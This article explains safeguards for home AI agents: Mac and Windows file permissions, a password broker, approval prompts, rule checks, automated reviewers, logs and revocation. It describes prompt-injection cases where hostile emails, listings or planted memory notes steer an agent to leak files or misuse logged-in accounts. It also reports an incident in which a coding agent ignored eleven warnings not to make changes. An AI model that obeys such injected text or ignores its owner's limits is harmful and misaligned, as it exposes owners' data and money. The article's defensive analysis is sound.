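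Tsai would also like a read-only option. He worries less about apps reading his data because he blocks most of them from the network. An agent that uses a remote model needs the network, so he can't block it the same way. A read-only setting would keep an agent that makes a mistake or is hijacked from changing or deleting Tom's files, but he would still need another safeguard to stop it from sending them elsewhere.

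Apple also makes an assistant that competes with these agents. MacRumors reports that Siri AI can do more in and across Apple's apps in iOS 27.3, and that developers can now create actions for Siri to carry out. If Siri on the Mac can reach Mail or Messages without sending users through the same screens, people may choose it because it is easier to set up. Full Disk Access was already too broad for agents, so this doesn't show that Apple tightened the permission to help Siri. But Apple could address that suspicion by giving other developers an equally convenient way to request narrow access.

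### Windows gives the agent its own account

In late 2025, Microsoft began testing an agent workspace in Windows 11 that gives an agent its own Windows account and desktop, where it can work while the owner uses the computer. The feature was off by default, and only an administrator could turn it on.

According to Microsoft's early documentation, an agent in the workspace could read and change six folders in the owner's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Microsoft then revised the design so that the agent has to ask for access to these folders. The owner can always allow it, decide each time, or never allow it.

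Like any separate user account, this one keeps the agent out of the owner's browser profile and SSH keys unless someone gives it access. It also makes it easier to tell afterwards whether the owner or the agent changed a file. But on most family computers, those six folders hold nearly every document and photograph worth stealing. If the owner clicks "always", the Windows design protects browser accounts and credentials much better than files such as a scanned passport in Documents.

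### Signing in without showing the model a password

File permissions don't control access to online accounts, which require a login. People often paste a password into the chat, which puts it in the agent's context and perhaps in a transcript. A credential broker avoids this by sending the password directly to the website, so the model never receives it.

1Password (2026) announced such a broker in October. It is meant to work with agents including OpenAI's dots, Muse and Anthropic's Claude Duet. When the agent reaches a login form, it uses its own digital key to identify itself to 1Password. The user sees which credential the agent wants and why, and approves or refuses on their own device. If the user approves, 1Password fills in the form directly, and the agent carries on with the task. Dots can already sign in this way, and an Anthropic executive said Claude Duet would get the feature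 soon.

Because the broker never gives the model the password, hostile text can't make the model reveal it, and an attacker can't steal it to use next month or try on other sites. An agent that works on another computer also can't approve a request on Tom's phone.

But the broker protects only the password. The agent still has the logged-in session, so other limits have to protect the account. If a hostile hotel listing steers Tom's agent after he has approved the login, the agent can look through his old bookings, change his details or buy something with a card saved on the site. The problem is worse with webmail, where one approved login opens years of messages.

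Websites can help by asking for the password again before a sensitive change, such as a new email address or a new payee. The broker would then have to ask Tom again, and the request ought to surprise him. Ending the session when the errand is finished also helps, provided the agent's program does it rather than relying on the model to do it.

### What a request for approval should show

Many of these safeguards end with a question to the owner, who needs the right facts to give a useful answer. Anna learns almost nothing from "Allow the agent to send an email?" A better request would include the full address, the fact that she has never written to it, the name of the attached file, and where the agent found the address. If the address came from a stranger's email, Anna has a reason to refuse.

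OpenAI's warning about unverified links is a reasonable example because it shows the user the address. The user may notice their own name in it, but an attacker could encode the data to look like meaningless characters.

Ordinary software, rather than the model, should supply the facts in an approval request. If the model writes the explanation, an attacker who controls the model can describe a theft as "send the requested document to the accountant". 1Password shows the user why an agent is requesting a login, but the reason presumably comes from the agent, so Tom should give more weight to the name of the site and the account.

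### Why people approve by habit

People pay less attention to even a good approval request when they get too many. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) cites a 2013 study by Akhawe and Felt of 25.4 million browser warnings, in which people clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. It also cites a 2020 review that found people start paying less attention to a warning after seeing it two or three times.

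People do heed some warnings. Akhawe and Felt also found that Firefox users clicked through only about a third of the equivalent warnings, and that users of both browsers clicked through less than a quarter of malware and phishing warnings. The design and subject of a warning clearly affect whether people heed it, as does how often they see it.

CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agent wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Laziness doesn't explain this habit, since they do review the code. They seem to treat the code as the product and the commands as a formality, even though a command can send a file off the computer without leaving any trace in the code. The survey relies on self-reports and doesn't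 show how often a careless approval caused harm.

OpenAI's figures help explain the habit. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user in manual mode, but an automated reviewer handled them instead, approving 713 and refusing seven.

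A person who clicked "allow" on all 720 requests without reading them would have agreed with that reviewer 99% of the time. Finding the seven that deserved a refusal would have taken two hours, at ten seconds per request. Approving by habit is a fairly natural response to those odds, and the user gets no signal when an approval is a mistake.

Frequent approval requests also lead people to turn the protection off. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switch Codex to Full Access mode, in which the environment enforces no rules. Many of the requests that annoyed them were for ordinary network calls or simple scripts. Requiring approval for everything can therefore leave a user less protected than requiring it for very little.

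### Fixed rules and a second check

Fixed rules in ordinary code can decide some requests without asking a person. Such a rule can refuse any payment above €400 or any attempt by the agent to change its own permissions, and an attacker can't get around it by persuasion. Apple replaced one permission prompt with a fixed rule in macOS 27. Crosley, in *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*, quotes the release notes, which say that an app trying to open the stored data of another developer's app no longer triggers a prompt. The system refuses by default, and a user who wants to allow the access has to go to the settings, so nobody can approve it by reflex.

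An instruction written in plain language for the model protects much less than a rule the program checks before each tool call, even if a settings page calls the instruction a rule. Digital Applied mentions a July 2025 incident at the coding company Replit in which an agent ignored eleven warnings in capital letters not to make changes. OpenAI lets owners of dots set preferences through Custom Rules, which protect far more if the program checks them than if the model only reads them.

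Fixed rules don't account well for an action's purpose. "Never send a file to a new address" would stop the theft of Anna's bank statement, but it would also stop her sending a translation to a new client. An outgoing filter, such as auto mode in Claude Code, handles these cases better. The automated reviewer in Codex is another such filter, and the safeguards OpenAI lists for dots include a separate check before they act.

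The reviewer in Codex greatly reduces interruptions. After the reviewer's seven refusals in the snapshot, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions stop for approval roughly 200 times less often than in manual mode, which is consistent with the snapshot's three interruptions instead of 720.

The approval rate doesn't show how accurate the reviewer is. To measure accuracy, someone would have to examine the 713 approved actions and count those that a careful person would have refused. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer performed well in tests with dangerous actions, and they claim only that it catches "many" of the actions people would want stopped. The reviewer is also a model, so an attacker may fool it too.

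Digital Applied proposes deciding how to treat each action by whether the owner can undo it. That is a better test than whether the action sounds technical, but it needs to count disclosure as permanent. For a household like Anna's, the division might look like this:

| Action | Who or what decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Write a draft, or sort files in one open folder | The agent | Anna can discard the draft or move the files back |
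| Reply to a regular client | An automated check | The reply should match what Anna asked for |
| Send a private file to a new address | Anna | She can't get the file back |
| Pay within a set limit | Anna | The amount is small, but the payee may be false |
| Pay above the limit, or change the agent's own permissions | A fixed rule refuses | No ordinary errand requires it |

With this arrangement, Anna might see a few requests a day, each about something she would recognise. She could still approve a false invoice because it looks right, but the payment limit would cap her loss.

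### Logs, revocation and undo

Some bad actions will get through, and the owner will then need to find out what happened. A useful log records each tool call with its time, its arguments, who or what approved it, and which messages and pages were in the model's context at the time. The agent's program, not the model, should write the log and store it where the agent can't edit it.

Companies get more help with this than families do. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes logs that let a company's administrators see how people use connected apps and what data they share. Tom has no administrator, so a plain daily list of what his agent sent, bought, deleted and signed in to would help him more than a complete technical record. A detailed log is also a new collection of private data, but it can often record that the agent opened a document without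 copying its text.

Revocation means taking access away. Owners of a dot can pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. Pausing an agent is the right first step, but it doesn't necessarily cancel tokens issued by other services or end its browser sessions. After a suspected attack, Tom should also disconnect the agent in the settings of his mail and travel accounts, sign out of all sessions there and change any password that has been in its context. He should check its memory before restarting it, because a planted note may steer it again.

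Control of the agent's account matters as much, because anyone who can sign in to Tom's ChatGPT account may be able to give his dot orders. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about ChatGPT’s new Advanced Account Security features* describes login alerts, more frequent sign-ins and a page that shows where the account is signed in. Those features help against intruders, but they wouldn't detect a hostile email that steers the agent during a legitimate session.

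Revoking a permission on a Mac can be hard. Tsai reports that some apps never appear in the relevant list after the user adds them. On his test Mac, the list shows several copies of his own app as separate entries without identifying which copy each one refers to, and removing one entry removes the others. He says undocumented commands can reset the permissions, but they often fail, and in the worst cases the user has to reinstall macOS. An owner who switches off an agent's access to a folder should therefore ask the agent for a harmless file in that folder and check that the request fails.

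An agent's mistakes are easiest to undo when the owner has prepared for them. A backup that the agent can't change lets the owner restore deleted files, and a mail program that holds outgoing messages for ten minutes gives the owner a chance to cancel one. Tom can have his agent book only fares that he can cancel for free until the evening, when he has time to look at them. If the agent sends a stranger a scan of his passport, he can cancel the passport and apply for a new one, but the stranger will still have his photograph and date of birth.
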